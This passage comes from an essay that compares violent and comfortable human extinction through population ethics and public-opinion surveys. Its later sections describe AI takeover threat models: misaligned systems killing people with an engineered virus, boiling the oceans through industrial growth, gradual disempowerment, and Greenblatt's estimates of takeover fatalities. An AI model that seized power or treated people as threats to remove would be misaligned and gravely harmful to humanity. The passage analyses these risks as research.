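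The argument is about wrongdoing, and Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to one another. The argument therefore leaves open whether the comfortable case would be a terrible outcome that wronged nobody. Someone who thinks the loss is the people who would never exist will also object that contractualism leaves them out from the start. Finneron-Burns shows what follows if only actual people can complain, but not whether their complaints are all that matters.

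### Does a happy life that never begins count as a loss?

In his last paper, Parfit attacks the principle that an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for no one. This principle would do more than any other to excuse the comfortable case. He gives the example of Clare. If she conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that causes no harm until it kills at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she ought to wait. But if she doesn't, she hasn't made things worse for the child she has, who gets forty good years and would otherwise never have existed.

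The same thing happens on a much larger scale. A policy of cheap energy might cause floods and heatwaves that kill many people centuries from now. But it would also change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations a different set of people would exist. Without the policy, its victims would never have been born. Parfit thinks the policy clearly makes things worse anyway.

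These examples make it hard to defend the comfortable case just by saying that it is worse for no one, but they don't show that it is worse than survival. Clare will have one child whatever she does, so her choice affects only which child is born, whereas extinction affects whether there will be any more people at all. Parfit himself says that cases in which the number of people varies are the hardest, and that thoughtful people disagree about whether extra happy lives make the world better.

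The philosopher Jeff McMahan addresses this question in *Human Extinction and the Morality of Procreation* (2024), and Roberts wrote her paper in reply. McMahan thinks extinction would be the worst outcome that could realistically happen. He argues that if Glover's drug makes things worse while benefiting every existing person, the explanation must involve the people who could have had good lives and now never will. He adds that those people must matter for their own sakes, not just as a way of increasing total happiness.

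Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter, that a happy life benefits the person who lives it, and even that never existing can be worse for someone than existing. But she thinks a person's loss makes an outcome worse only if that person exists in it at some point. A child's loss counts if her parents have her and give her a needlessly painful life, but not if they never have her. As Roberts puts it, we don't have to have children, but if we do, we should make things better for them.

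She calls the resulting position restricted neutrality. On this view, adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse, other things being equal. The restriction deals with an objection from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose parents could have no child, a moderately happy child, or the same child with a much happier life, without making anyone else worse off. If they choose the moderately happy life, the child exists and is worse off than they could have been, so the choice is not neutral.

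One of McMahan's two main arguments against this kind of neutrality starts from a belief that almost everyone shares, that it is bad, for the child's sake, to create a child whose life will be nothing but misery. By the same reasoning, it should be good, for the child's sake, to create a happy child. Roberts replies that the miserable child exists in the outcome where she suffers, but the happy child doesn't exist in the outcome where she misses out. The two cases do differ in this way, but anyone who thinks the happy child's absence matters will want to know why the difference should be decisive.

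In his other argument, McMahan imagines that we could populate a distant planet. Most of the people there would have lives well worth living, but in a population that large some would certainly have bad ones. If the bad lives count against the plan and the good lives don't count for it, we seem to be forbidden to go ahead. McMahan finds this unacceptable and thinks we would be required to populate the planet.

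Roberts tries to show that going ahead with the plan is at least permissible. Before the choice, every possible inhabitant has a high chance of a very good life and a small chance of a bad one. We often accept such a gamble on behalf of someone who already exists, as when a parent chooses a treatment that will probably greatly improve a child's life but could leave the child worse off. On this argument, the plan is permissible because the gamble is good for each inhabitant, not because the happy people make up for the miserable ones.

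But she also accepts that if we populate the planet and some people there are miserable, the outcome is worse than leaving it empty. The same reasoning applies to Earth, where some lives will almost certainly be miserable if humanity survives for millions of years. Comfortable extinction would then be a better outcome than survival, other things being equal, although we would be permitted to bring survival about. People who adopt neutrality to avoid a duty to create billions of happy people may be unwilling to accept that it also gives them a reason to be glad of extinction.

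Her best examples concern trade-offs between existing and possible people. Nearly everyone would say that a father couldn't make up for mistreating his child by having twenty more children who are happy, and Roberts doubts that any larger number would be enough. If that is right, no number of future lives could compensate for the harm done to present people in the violent case. But future lives could still count for something, since we might think both that the father wrongs his child in a way that no benefit to others could excuse and that a world with more happy children is better.

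McMahan ends with a dilemma. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many of us believe. If it is strong, it explains why extinction would be so bad, but people also have a duty to have children much more often than most of us would accept. The dilemma is less severe for a longtermist who thinks that many weak reasons add up. On this view, one couple's decision not to have a child would be a small loss, and extinction would repeat that loss an enormous number of times. Anyone who agrees with Roberts that the numbers don't matter here can't give this reply.

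### Is humanity worth preserving for its own sake?

Frick looks for a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on a reason to create happy people. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, as a natural wonder, a great work of art or a culture might be. The right response to something with final value is to want it to survive. We can want tigers to survive without wanting as many tigers as possible, and on Frick's view we can similarly want humanity to survive without believing that anyone ought to have a large family.

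Frick adds that humanity should survive in a flourishing state, not as a species that "grimly soldiers on". On this account, the comfortable case and Glover's happy world are both much worse than survival, but the loss need not grow with the number of future people. A supporter of Frick could therefore think that both extinctions are tragedies and that killing eight billion people makes one of them far worse.

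Other philosophers have proposed reasons that don't rest on adding up welfare. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that if humanity ended now, the great sacrifices people made in the past for its long-term future would be in vain. *Unfinished Business* (2023) develops Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business unfinished. A complete scientific theory of the universe might be one example. If a few more decades were enough to finish some of this business, the comfortable case would be better than the violent one for a reason unrelated to how pleasant those decades were.

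James Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that we should be suspicious of all these additional values. He thinks the welfare of future people is enough to explain why we should prevent extinction. He sets early deaths aside by supposing a comfortable extinction, in which the last generation lives out its natural span. He then asks how good future lives would have to be for survival to be better than extinction.

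Extinction is clearly better than a future in which every life is miserable, but survival is better if every life would be at least barely worth living. Suppose every future life would be just barely not worth living, and we could improve them one at a time until all were just barely worth living. At some point, survival would become better than extinction. If only welfare matters, this happens when the good lives start to outweigh the bad. But if humanity's existence has additional value, survival should become better a little earlier, while the bad still slightly outweighs the good.

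The difficulty is to say how much earlier. If the additional value can't outweigh even one extra bad life, it is trivially small, and Frick's view hardly differs from the view that only welfare matters. If it can outweigh more, the view's defenders need to say how many bad lives, and Fanciullo can't see what would justify any particular answer. He considers the reply that some things are only roughly comparable. We might say that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius without saying that they were exactly equal, and survival and extinction could be like that over part of the range. But survival would still become definitely worse at some point, and the choice of that point would again look arbitrary.

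Fanciullo admits that he hasn't shown these views to be false. The same problem arises whenever we compare very different things. Nobody can say exactly how much a city should spend to save its cathedral, but this doesn't show that the cathedral's only value is the pleasure it gives visitors. His objection is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use Frick's value in a calculation, because there is no obvious number to assign to it.

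Counting only welfare gives exact answers, but some of them are hard to believe. Owen Clifton, in work that Queen's University announced in 2025, points out that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia if its population were large enough. Someone who cares only about the total would then have to mourn the loss of the dystopia more than the loss of the utopia. Most people who worry about extinction care about how good the lost future would have been, not just how large.

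### Does it matter when the end comes?

Humanity will not last forever, because the stars will eventually burn out and the universe will become too cold for life. In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), James Lenman argues that this undermines the idea that early extinction is worse from an impersonal point of view. Some generation has to be the last and see its projects come to nothing, and it is not obvious why this should happen to people in the distant future rather than to us. Brooke Alan Trisel finds this argument convincing in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* (2004).

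If we reasoned the same way about individuals, it wouldn't matter whether someone died at thirty or at eighty, since everyone dies eventually. But the later death is usually better because the person gets fifty more years of life. In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield gives this account of why death is bad and asks whether it also works for a species. Extra centuries for humanity would mostly benefit people who would not otherwise have existed. So they make things better only if it is good to add such people, or if humanity's longer survival is good in itself. Lenman's argument works against someone who rejects both claims, but a supporter of the total view can reply that a longer history contains more good lives.

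Lenman doesn't think present people should be indifferent to extinction. He compares our feelings about it to those of a couple who had hoped to raise children and discover they can't. From a particular generation's point of view, being the last is a misfortune. Handfield adds that reasons of this kind always favour delay. If humanity lasts a little longer, the people who would have been the last generation are better off. The new last generation suffers the misfortune instead, but isn't worse off, because it would not otherwise have existed. Every generation can reason this way, although one will eventually have to be the last.

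He also warns that the impersonal reasons may one day count against continuing humanity. The longer humanity survives, the more likely it is to reach a time when new lives would be so bad that it would be better not to create them. People might then feel strongly attached to keeping humanity going despite having good moral reasons to stop.

Timing can also make extinction look less important than it is. Mogensen describes the objection that extinction is never a great loss, because if it hadn't happened, the most likely alternative would be the same disaster slightly later. A similar puzzle arises when a bus kills a young woman who steps off the kerb without looking. If the crash hadn't killed her at once, she might have died of her injuries a few weeks later, but we don't conclude that she lost only a few weeks of life. We compare her death with the life she could have had if there had been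 no crash. The survival case makes the same comparison for humanity, because it assumes that the danger has gone away rather than been delayed.

### Would the comfortable case be comfortable?

Samuel Scheffler (2012) argued in his Berkeley lectures, *The Afterlife*, that people might not be able to live well for decades if they were going to leave nobody behind. The arguments so far depend on the assumption that they could. Scheffler used "the afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other people after our own deaths, and he thought that we depend on it much more than we realise.

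Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine two scenarios. In the doomsday scenario, you will live a normal lifespan, but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. Most people would be horrified, but this might be because their children and friends would be killed. In the infertility scenario, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody has been born for more than twenty-five years, and humanity is slowly dying out. Everyone alive can still expect to live a full life, so that explanation no longer applies.

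Scheffler conjectured that people in this situation would lose interest in much of what they now care about. This is easy to believe about cancer research or political reform, whose benefits may be decades away. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* reports that he also suggested people might care less about art, music, history and philosophy, and possibly even food, drink and sex. James's characters suffer from "lassitude, depression, ill-defined malaise", as quoted in a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare.

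He concluded from this that, in a sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, as Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* explains. We know that we and everyone we love will die, and we still find our lives worthwhile, but we might not if we knew that humanity was about to end.

The evidence for all this is a novel and our guesses about how we would feel. In a published reply, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt doubted that the effects would spread so far. He thought comfort and pleasure would still have a point if there were no future generations, as would anything else we value for its own sake. Friends could still enjoy a meal together, and a mathematician might still want to know whether a theorem was true. People might also replace the projects that no longer made sense with ones that did. Many people with terminal illnesses still find meaning in what they do, although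 they usually expect the people and causes they care about to outlive them.

It also matters whether people know they are the last generation. If the danger builds up unnoticed, as in the slower route to extinction that Growiec and Prettner describe, they might live happily until the end. Glover's drug removes the distress differently, by making people content with what they know. But Handfield points out that ignorance won't protect us if our lives need humanity to actually have a future, and not just our belief that it has one. A medical researcher who spends forty years on a cure that nobody will live to use has wasted much of her effort, even if she never finds out.

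If Scheffler is right, equivalence theorists can no longer treat the comfortable case as harmless. Suppose that knowing about the end made each of the forty years only half as good. The difference between the two extinctions would then fall from about 330 billion good life-years to 165 billion. On the total view, this would hardly change the comparison with survival. But for someone who cares only about present people, the comfortable case would now be much worse than survival instead of equally good.

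This gives people who don't care about future generations for their own sake a reason to want them to exist, but it doesn't make them longtermists. Handfield assumes that our projects need other people to carry them on for a substantial but limited time after we die. The researcher's work would have been worthwhile if people had used her cure for a few centuries, so extinction in the year 5000 would take little away from her. Michael Cholbi agrees that we have reason to hope humanity will outlive us, but thinks people can share this hope without valuing things in quite the way Scheffler describes.

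Few of these philosophers compare the two extinctions directly, so many of the verdicts below are inferences from what they say. The verdicts assume that existing people live equally long in the comfortable and survival cases, that the last generation freely chooses not to have children, and that nothing kills that generation early.

| Theory | Gap between the violent and comfortable cases | Gap between the comfortable case and survival |
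|---|---|---|
| Total view | Large, but tiny beside a long and good future | Enormous if the future is long and good |
| Equivalence view (Torres) | Enormous | None if nobody suffers |
| Pro-extinction view (Benatar) | Very large, because of the killing | The comfortable case is better |
| Contractualism (Finneron-Burns) | The violent case is a grave wrong | No wrong unless existing people suffer |
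| Final value of humanity (Frick) | Very large, because of the killing | Large, whatever the number of future people |
| Happy lives matter for their own sake (McMahan) | Very large, because of the killing | Very large, if the reason to create happy people is strong |
| Restricted neutrality (Roberts) | Very large | None if all future lives are happy; the comfortable case is better if some are miserable |
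| Generation-centred view (Lenman) | Very large for people alive now | Bad for the last generation, but not clearly worse impersonally |
| Dependence on future people (Scheffler) | Smaller than it seems if people know they are the last | Large even for people alive now |

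## How do people judge extinction without killing when they are asked?

Arguments about extinction often appeal to what most people would think, as when Parfit guesses how they would compare his two nuclear wars, or when Frick uses Glover's drug. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's question to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, and one of their variations is fairly close to Glover's drug.

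Schubert and colleagues asked British adults, recruited online, to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. About one in six gave another ranking and did not get the second question. The researchers classed anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

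The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,251 participants to one of five versions. They repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave two of the versions to 196 University of Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk group |
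|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Kills people, and any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about which difference most people would choose. Roughly four in five members of the public chose the first. Anyone who counts only deaths would do the same, because with today's population the first 80% would be about 6.6 billion deaths and the last 20% about 1.6 billion.

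### Taking the deaths away

In the sterilisation version, the catastrophe kills nobody but leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. The share who found extinction uniquely bad doubled in Britain. In the United States it rose by ten percentage points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the paper's abstract omits this caveat. In the pooled samples, the share rose from 22% to 39%. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

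Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually judge extinction by its immediate victims, and that they look further ahead when the harm to those victims is smaller. They interpret the zebra result the same way. But many people care about zebras mainly as a species, so they might find zebra extinction uniquely bad even if they thought a lot about the victims.

People who changed their answer may still think extinction is worse when it involves killing. Suppose someone thinks that losing humanity's future is as bad as three billion deaths, and that being made sterile is a tenth as bad as dying. If the catastrophe kills people, the first step is as bad as 6.6 billion deaths and the second as bad as 4.6 billion, so they choose the first. If it sterilises people, the steps are as bad as about 0.7 billion and 3.2 billion deaths, so they choose the second. They value humanity's future equally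 in both cases, and they think killing everyone is about three times as bad as sterilising everyone.

More surprisingly, 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans still chose the first difference when nobody died. One explanation is that sterilisation still has victims. Many people would be devastated to learn that they could never have children, and the first step sterilises four times as many people as the second. Glover's drug avoids this problem by making everyone content. Participants also had to infer from the sterilisation text that humanity would die out, and some may have assumed that doctors would find a cure.

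Later surveys asked about suffering more directly. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that Americans thought painful extinction would be worse than painless extinction, but on average considered both bad. This conflicts with a strict equivalence view, on which a painless and voluntary end would be no loss, and with the idea that the manner of extinction hardly matters. But a painless extinction might still kill everyone tomorrow, so the question doesn't isolate the effect of the decades of good life that people would have in the comfortable case but not in the violent one.

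Coleman and colleagues also asked people what they had imagined. Most had assumed a catastrophe that involved a great deal of suffering and killed everyone alive. So when people are asked in a poll only about "human extinction", their answers are mostly about something like the violent case.

Schubert and colleagues did weigh deaths against the lost future in a question about whether someone would rather prevent a painless extinction or a catastrophe that kills half of humanity but from which the survivors recover. They asked only the existential risk group, whose members had already decided that preventing such risks mattered most.

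### Making the future vivid

The other two versions kept the deaths and added information about the future. In one, participants read a short reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. In the other, humanity goes on to live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression, even if it first has to recover from the loss of 80% of its people.

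In both countries, the reminder roughly doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, so some had evidently not been thinking about the long run. But half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still chose the first difference after reading it, so overlooking the long run can't be the whole explanation. These participants may have expected less of the future than longtermists do. In a separate American survey by Schubert and colleagues, people on average expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse.

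The utopian version had the largest effect, but besides describing a better future, it guaranteed that humanity would recover fully from the 80% catastrophe. The basic version gave no such guarantee. If some people who read it thought that losing 80% of the population would permanently cripple civilisation, they would have counted much of the lost future in the first difference. The 23% may therefore understate how many people care about the long run.

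Even so, a third of the Americans who read about the utopia thought the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference. A supporter of the total view could hardly give that answer. These participants seem to hold something closer to a person-affecting view, unless they didn't believe in the utopia.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might find extinction uniquely bad if they thought about it more carefully. As evidence, they cite the effect of the reminder and the finding that participants who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But people who are good at such puzzles may differ from others in many ways, and the test doesn't show what anyone would conclude after reflection.

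### Do people value additional happy lives?

Someone might find extinction uniquely bad because it prevents happy lives, or because they want humanity to continue for its own sake. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, studied the first attitude. They asked Americans to imagine a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, and to say whether adding one extremely happy person would make it better or worse. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant "equally good", the average answer was 5.1. Adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.1, about as far below the midpoint as 5.1 is above it.

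This counts against the claim that neutrality about creating happy people is common sense. An earlier study by the economist Dean Spears also counts against it. He asked participants about a couple deciding whether to have another child, and only 15% thought the child's suffering would be relevant to the decision but the child's happiness would not.

However, the same experiments give little support to the enormous totals of future welfare that longtermists use in their arguments. Caviola and colleagues described pairs of civilisations that would each last for millions of years, with happy inhabitants and no shortage of resources. Participants preferred 10,000 people alive at a time to 1,000. The preference weakened when the choice was between ten million and one million, and it reversed when the choice was between ten billion and one billion. The median ideal population was 1.5 million.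 Some participants may still have been thinking about crowding, even though the researchers told them to assume there would be none. But if the answers are sincere, most people think it good that happy people exist without thinking that ten times as many is ten times as good.

People also become more demanding when they judge a whole population instead of one extra person. Caviola and colleagues found that participants wanted between one and a half and three times as many happy people as unhappy ones before calling a population good overall. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a study in which people wanted, on average, about a hundred happy lives for every unhappy one before pressing a button to create a new world. The Center campaigns to make preventing suffering a priority, and a few extreme answers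 could have raised the average. Still, someone who wanted even ten happy lives for every unhappy one might doubt whether humanity's survival would be good overall.

Some evidence supports the second attitude as well. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, report that people prefer a long human history with few people alive at a time, such as a million people for 300,000 years, to a shorter and more populous one. They interpret this as a wish for humanity to continue that goes beyond concern for welfare. Frick's view would predict this preference, but the total view gives no reason for it if the number and quality of lives are the same.

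### Extinction among other priorities

In the 2026 paper, Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight aims for society. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Opinions varied more about preventing extinction than about any other aim.

This does not by itself show that people care more about present welfare than about the long future, because on the participants' own estimates extinction is a serious danger to people now alive. Their median estimate was a 5% chance of extinction within a hundred years. If the danger came within the lifetimes of most people alive today, a 5% chance of killing everyone would amount to about 400 million expected deaths, without counting future people. Someone who took that number seriously and thought society could do much to reduce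 the risk would have reason to put extinction near the top even on a person-affecting view.

Perhaps they didn't take the number seriously. People in another of the surveys said that the risk would have to reach about 30% before it became society's highest priority, and in China the median answer was 40%. Coleman and colleagues tried to lower this threshold by first asking some participants about a risk to a city of one million people. The threshold fell from 20% to 9.5%, but participants' priorities stayed the same. In another experiment, participants spent 10–15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. This didn't change their priorities either, which is weak evidence against the idea that a little more reflection would make most people longtermists.

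The answers also depend heavily on how researchers ask. In an earlier survey that mentioned no competing aims, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's "very highest priority". In one of the two experiments, people who received no intervention leaned slightly towards preventing extinction over five current problems. In the second, two months later, a similar group leaned slightly towards the current problems. The experiments asked the questions in a different order, which may be enough to explain the difference. Nearly all of these participants were volunteers on survey websites, and most had probably never considered the questions.

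Polls about AI show a similar gap between what people believe and what they prioritise. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter can worry about AI and still put the cost of living and healthcare first.

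Few surveys separate death from loss of control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event, adapted a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers about the probability that AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The researchers' median answer was 5%, and the Harvard audience's was between 40% and 60%, although people worried about AI were probably more likely to attend. We can't tell from either number whether people expected to be killed or to live under the control of machines.

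The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) comes closer to separating them. The institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, asked 2,000 American adults to rate reasons for not developing advanced AI. Extinction, the replacement or enfeeblement of humans, and the concentration of power were among the highest rated. But people may rate a reason highly because they think the outcome is likely or because they think it would be terrible, so the ratings don't show which outcome they would find worst.

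### Are these answers evidence about ethics?

Philosophers routinely support a theory by saying that almost everyone believes its implications. If almost everyone turns out not to believe them, the theory loses some of its support. Caviola and colleagues note that moral philosophers generally find neutrality about creating happy people intuitive, but their participants did not. Defenders of neutrality can still argue for it on other grounds, as Roberts does, but they can't easily appeal to common sense.

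Many of the answers are inconsistent, which is the case against treating them as moral evidence. In one experiment by Caviola and colleagues, participants tended to prefer a world of 2,000 miserable people to a world of 1,000 if the extra thousand were slightly less miserable than the rest. But when asked in general terms whether it would be good to add such people, participants said it would be bad, so both answers can't be right. Caviola and colleagues describe their work as purely descriptive, and in an online discussion, *The psychology of population ethics*, one of them warns against simply accepting people's first reactions to such dilemmas.

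Schubert and colleagues take a position in between. They think the usual answer to Parfit's question partly reflects a failure to consider the long term, so it may not be what people would believe on reflection. But an equivalence theorist could make the same complaint about the utopian version, which has several sentences about a wonderful future and only one about the billions of dead. None of the five versions describes the deaths in similar detail. We can't tell which answer is distorted without knowing how much attention the future deserves, which is what the philosophers disagree about.

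The answers are better evidence about what the public will support. Coleman and colleagues point out that people may reject policies experts recommend if the two groups see the risks differently. For AI policy, this suggests that warnings about trillions of lost future lives will at first persuade only a minority, while most people already accept that killing everyone would be terrible.

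## Which AI outcomes would leave people comfortable, and does "existential risk" cover them?

Losing control to AI could end in sudden killing, which is what most people picture when asked about extinction. It could also leave humanity alive for decades or permanently, and some people might live better than anyone does today.

AI systems might kill people in order to take over. If the systems were only a little more capable than humanity, people could still threaten them by launching missiles, sabotaging data centres or building a rival AI, and the systems could use an engineered virus to remove that threat. Even a failed takeover attempt could kill large numbers of people. People might also die later, as a by-product of industrial growth. Systems in full control of the world might build factories and power plants so fast that the heat boiled the oceans, or take the biosphere apart for materials.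 Either would kill almost everyone, even if the systems had no hostility towards people.

AI systems might instead leave people alive on a small share of the available resources. People could live in sealed shelters, or they could keep the whole Earth while machines settled the rest of the galaxy. Life might be very good, because a tiny part of what the machines produced would make everyone rich by present standards. But people would have no say in whether this arrangement continued.

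People could also lose power without anyone seizing it, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. Companies and governments would gradually hand over decisions to AI systems that did the work better or more cheaply. People's welfare now depends partly on their usefulness as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI systems filled those roles, institutions would have less reason to keep people well off, and people would have less power to insist on it. People might end up living comfortably without working, or they might become poor.

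The comfortable case requires that humanity die out as well as lose control. People who got everything they wanted from machines might have so few children that the population fell to zero over a century or two. Or humanity might die out suddenly after some good decades, as in the slower route that Growiec and Prettner describe.

| Outcome | What happens to people alive now | Does humanity go extinct? | Closest case |
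|---|---|---|---|
| Killing during a takeover | Many or all die early | Possibly | Violent |
| Death through industrial growth | Most or all die early | Probably | Violent |
| Survival on a small share of resources | They live on, well or badly | No | Neither extinction |
| Gradual disempowerment | It depends on whether institutions still support them | Not necessarily | Could become any of the others |
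| Slow decline with few births | They live out their lives | Yes, after a century or more | Comfortable |
| Good service followed by a hidden harm | They get good decades, then die | Yes | Comfortable |

### How many people would a takeover kill?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems took over. He warns that the topic is very speculative, but guesses that about 50% of people alive at the time would die, on average across the different ways a takeover could go, and that humanity would go extinct in about 25% of takeovers.

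His definitions determine which outcomes these figures cover. Greenblatt defines a takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power. He would not call it a takeover if people gradually traded their power away and the systems mostly kept their side of the deals. Extinction means every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover, excluding cases where people make an informed decision to die out. His 25% therefore leaves out the gentlest version of the comfortable case. He counts some things as death that a doctor would not, such as rewiring people's brains to make them approve of the AI. But he doesn't count uploading (scanning someone's brain and running it on a computer) if the person consents or would be content with it on reflection.

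He starts with industrial growth, which he thinks would kill everyone unless the AI systems had some reason to prevent it. Moving people into shelters would probably delay the growth by less than a month and reduce the resources the systems could eventually reach by well under a billionth, so even a very weak motive might be enough for them to save people.

1. There is about an 85% chance that the systems have at least a weak motive to keep people alive.
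2. There is about a 20% chance that a weak motive would not be enough. The systems might be too impatient to accept any delay, or several of them might be locked in a race. They might also never get round to such a tiny priority.
3. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a weak motive exists and is enough.
4. A much stronger motive, which Greenblatt considers perhaps 30% likely, would overcome most of these obstacles. The systems might also not want rapid growth. Allowing for both, he arrives at a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance of extinction.
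5. The systems might actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, for example because training left them with strange goals about humans. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.
6. If industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself kills about 25% of people on average and has a 5% chance of killing everyone.

The three chances of extinction add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points. That brings expected deaths to about half of all people, or about four billion at today's population. Under his definition, extinction could come after everyone alive now has died of old age, but the sum counts them all as victims, so his 25% is in effect an estimate of violent extinction.

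An average of half doesn't make half a likely result. One commenter on Hutchinson's post thinks a takeover would probably kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%. In a comment after publishing his notes, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and the chance that it causes something like extinction to about 25%. If his other figures stayed the same, the overall chance of extinction would be about a third.

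### Would slight care for humans be enough?

Much of the discussion beneath Greenblatt's notes concerns the weak motive. One commenter imagines a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. She doesn't spend 1% of her money on apples, because she would always rather have another peach. A billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. An AI system that slightly preferred a world with humans in it might still choose the galaxy.

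Greenblatt replies that he has a different kind of caring in mind. Some people would give a tiny share of their wealth to a cause however rich they became, and he thinks few of us would kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Critics answer that this is true of humans, but a system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever behaviour gets results, might have nothing like it. They add that respect for the wishes of existing beings is a very specific thing for an AI to acquire, and that if we could count on it, most of the alignment problem would already be solved. Greenblatt points out that humans developed some of this respect even though it is just as specific. But humans are only one example, and they have often treated weaker groups and other species appallingly.

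He relies even more on trade. Aliens that the AI met later might compensate it for having spared us. It might also make an "acausal" trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other will behave. Asked how much of his optimism about weak motives came from trade, he said perhaps 60%, with the rest coming from the AI's own concern for humans.

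But the potential buyers might not want what we want. They might prefer to keep us as frozen specimens or in a pleasant zoo. One critic thought even a 10% chance that trade would let us straightforwardly survive was too high. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for us as death, but his estimate depends heavily on trade. In the same exchange, he put the chance that AI systems would care enough for their own reasons at about 35%. If that were the only source of a weak motive, the 70% in his third step would fall to 28%. People who doubt that unknown aliens would trade for our survival should therefore expect far more deaths than he does.

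A similar disagreement concerns how many people the takeover itself would kill. Greenblatt notes that human coups usually kill only a small part of the population. Critics reply that coup leaders want a population to rule and foreigners to trade with, whereas an AI system might need neither. He answers that a system gaining control step by step might have little to gain from mass killing, which would provoke a response early on and be unnecessary later.

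Survivors might not be comfortable. One commenter bets that many people, including religious people who hope for an afterlife, would be more frightened of being uploaded and traded to aliens than of dying. Greenblatt's count leaves out anyone who would accept being uploaded on reflection, but a person about to be scanned might still regard it as the end of their life. Greenblatt also notes that some outcomes for people now alive could be worse than death.

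### Why the number might not matter

Greenblatt says that disagreements about these figures are not "very action-guiding" on typical worldviews. He thinks people should act in much the same way whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90%, and whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90%. With today's population, the difference between killing 25% of people and killing 90% is about 5.3 billion deaths.

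Greenblatt notes that even if humanity survived an AI takeover, it would lose control and the future would probably be much worse. This is an openly longtermist reason to group takeovers that people survive with those that kill them. For someone who cares mainly about that future, the takeover does most of the damage, whether or not the AI systems then kill anyone.

People who care only about the present generation might agree with him for another reason. A takeover that killed a quarter of humanity would cause two billion deaths, which is reason enough to want to prevent it. The exact death toll may matter very little if the only question is whether to try to stop a takeover.

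The share of people a takeover would kill matters more for other questions. Greenblatt mentions that some measures might reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts, such as a deliberately released pandemic, without stopping an eventual takeover. Such measures do little for the long future if humanity loses control anyway, but they could save billions of people now alive. The share killed also matters to someone deciding how much risk to accept for faster medical progress. A 10% chance of takeover gives the average person a 5% chance of death if takeovers kill half of humanity, and a 9% chance if they kill 90%.

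### What "existential risk" includes

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* sorts possible catastrophes into four kinds, and only "bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into anything greater. In a "shriek", an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", such a civilisation slowly loses almost everything we value. People alive today could live comfortably through any of the last three.

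In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi describe a misaligned superintelligence that takes over and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as we have conserved giant pandas. They count this as an existential catastrophe, although humanity has not gone extinct. The surviving humans might be well fed and happy, since the example doesn't specify how they live.

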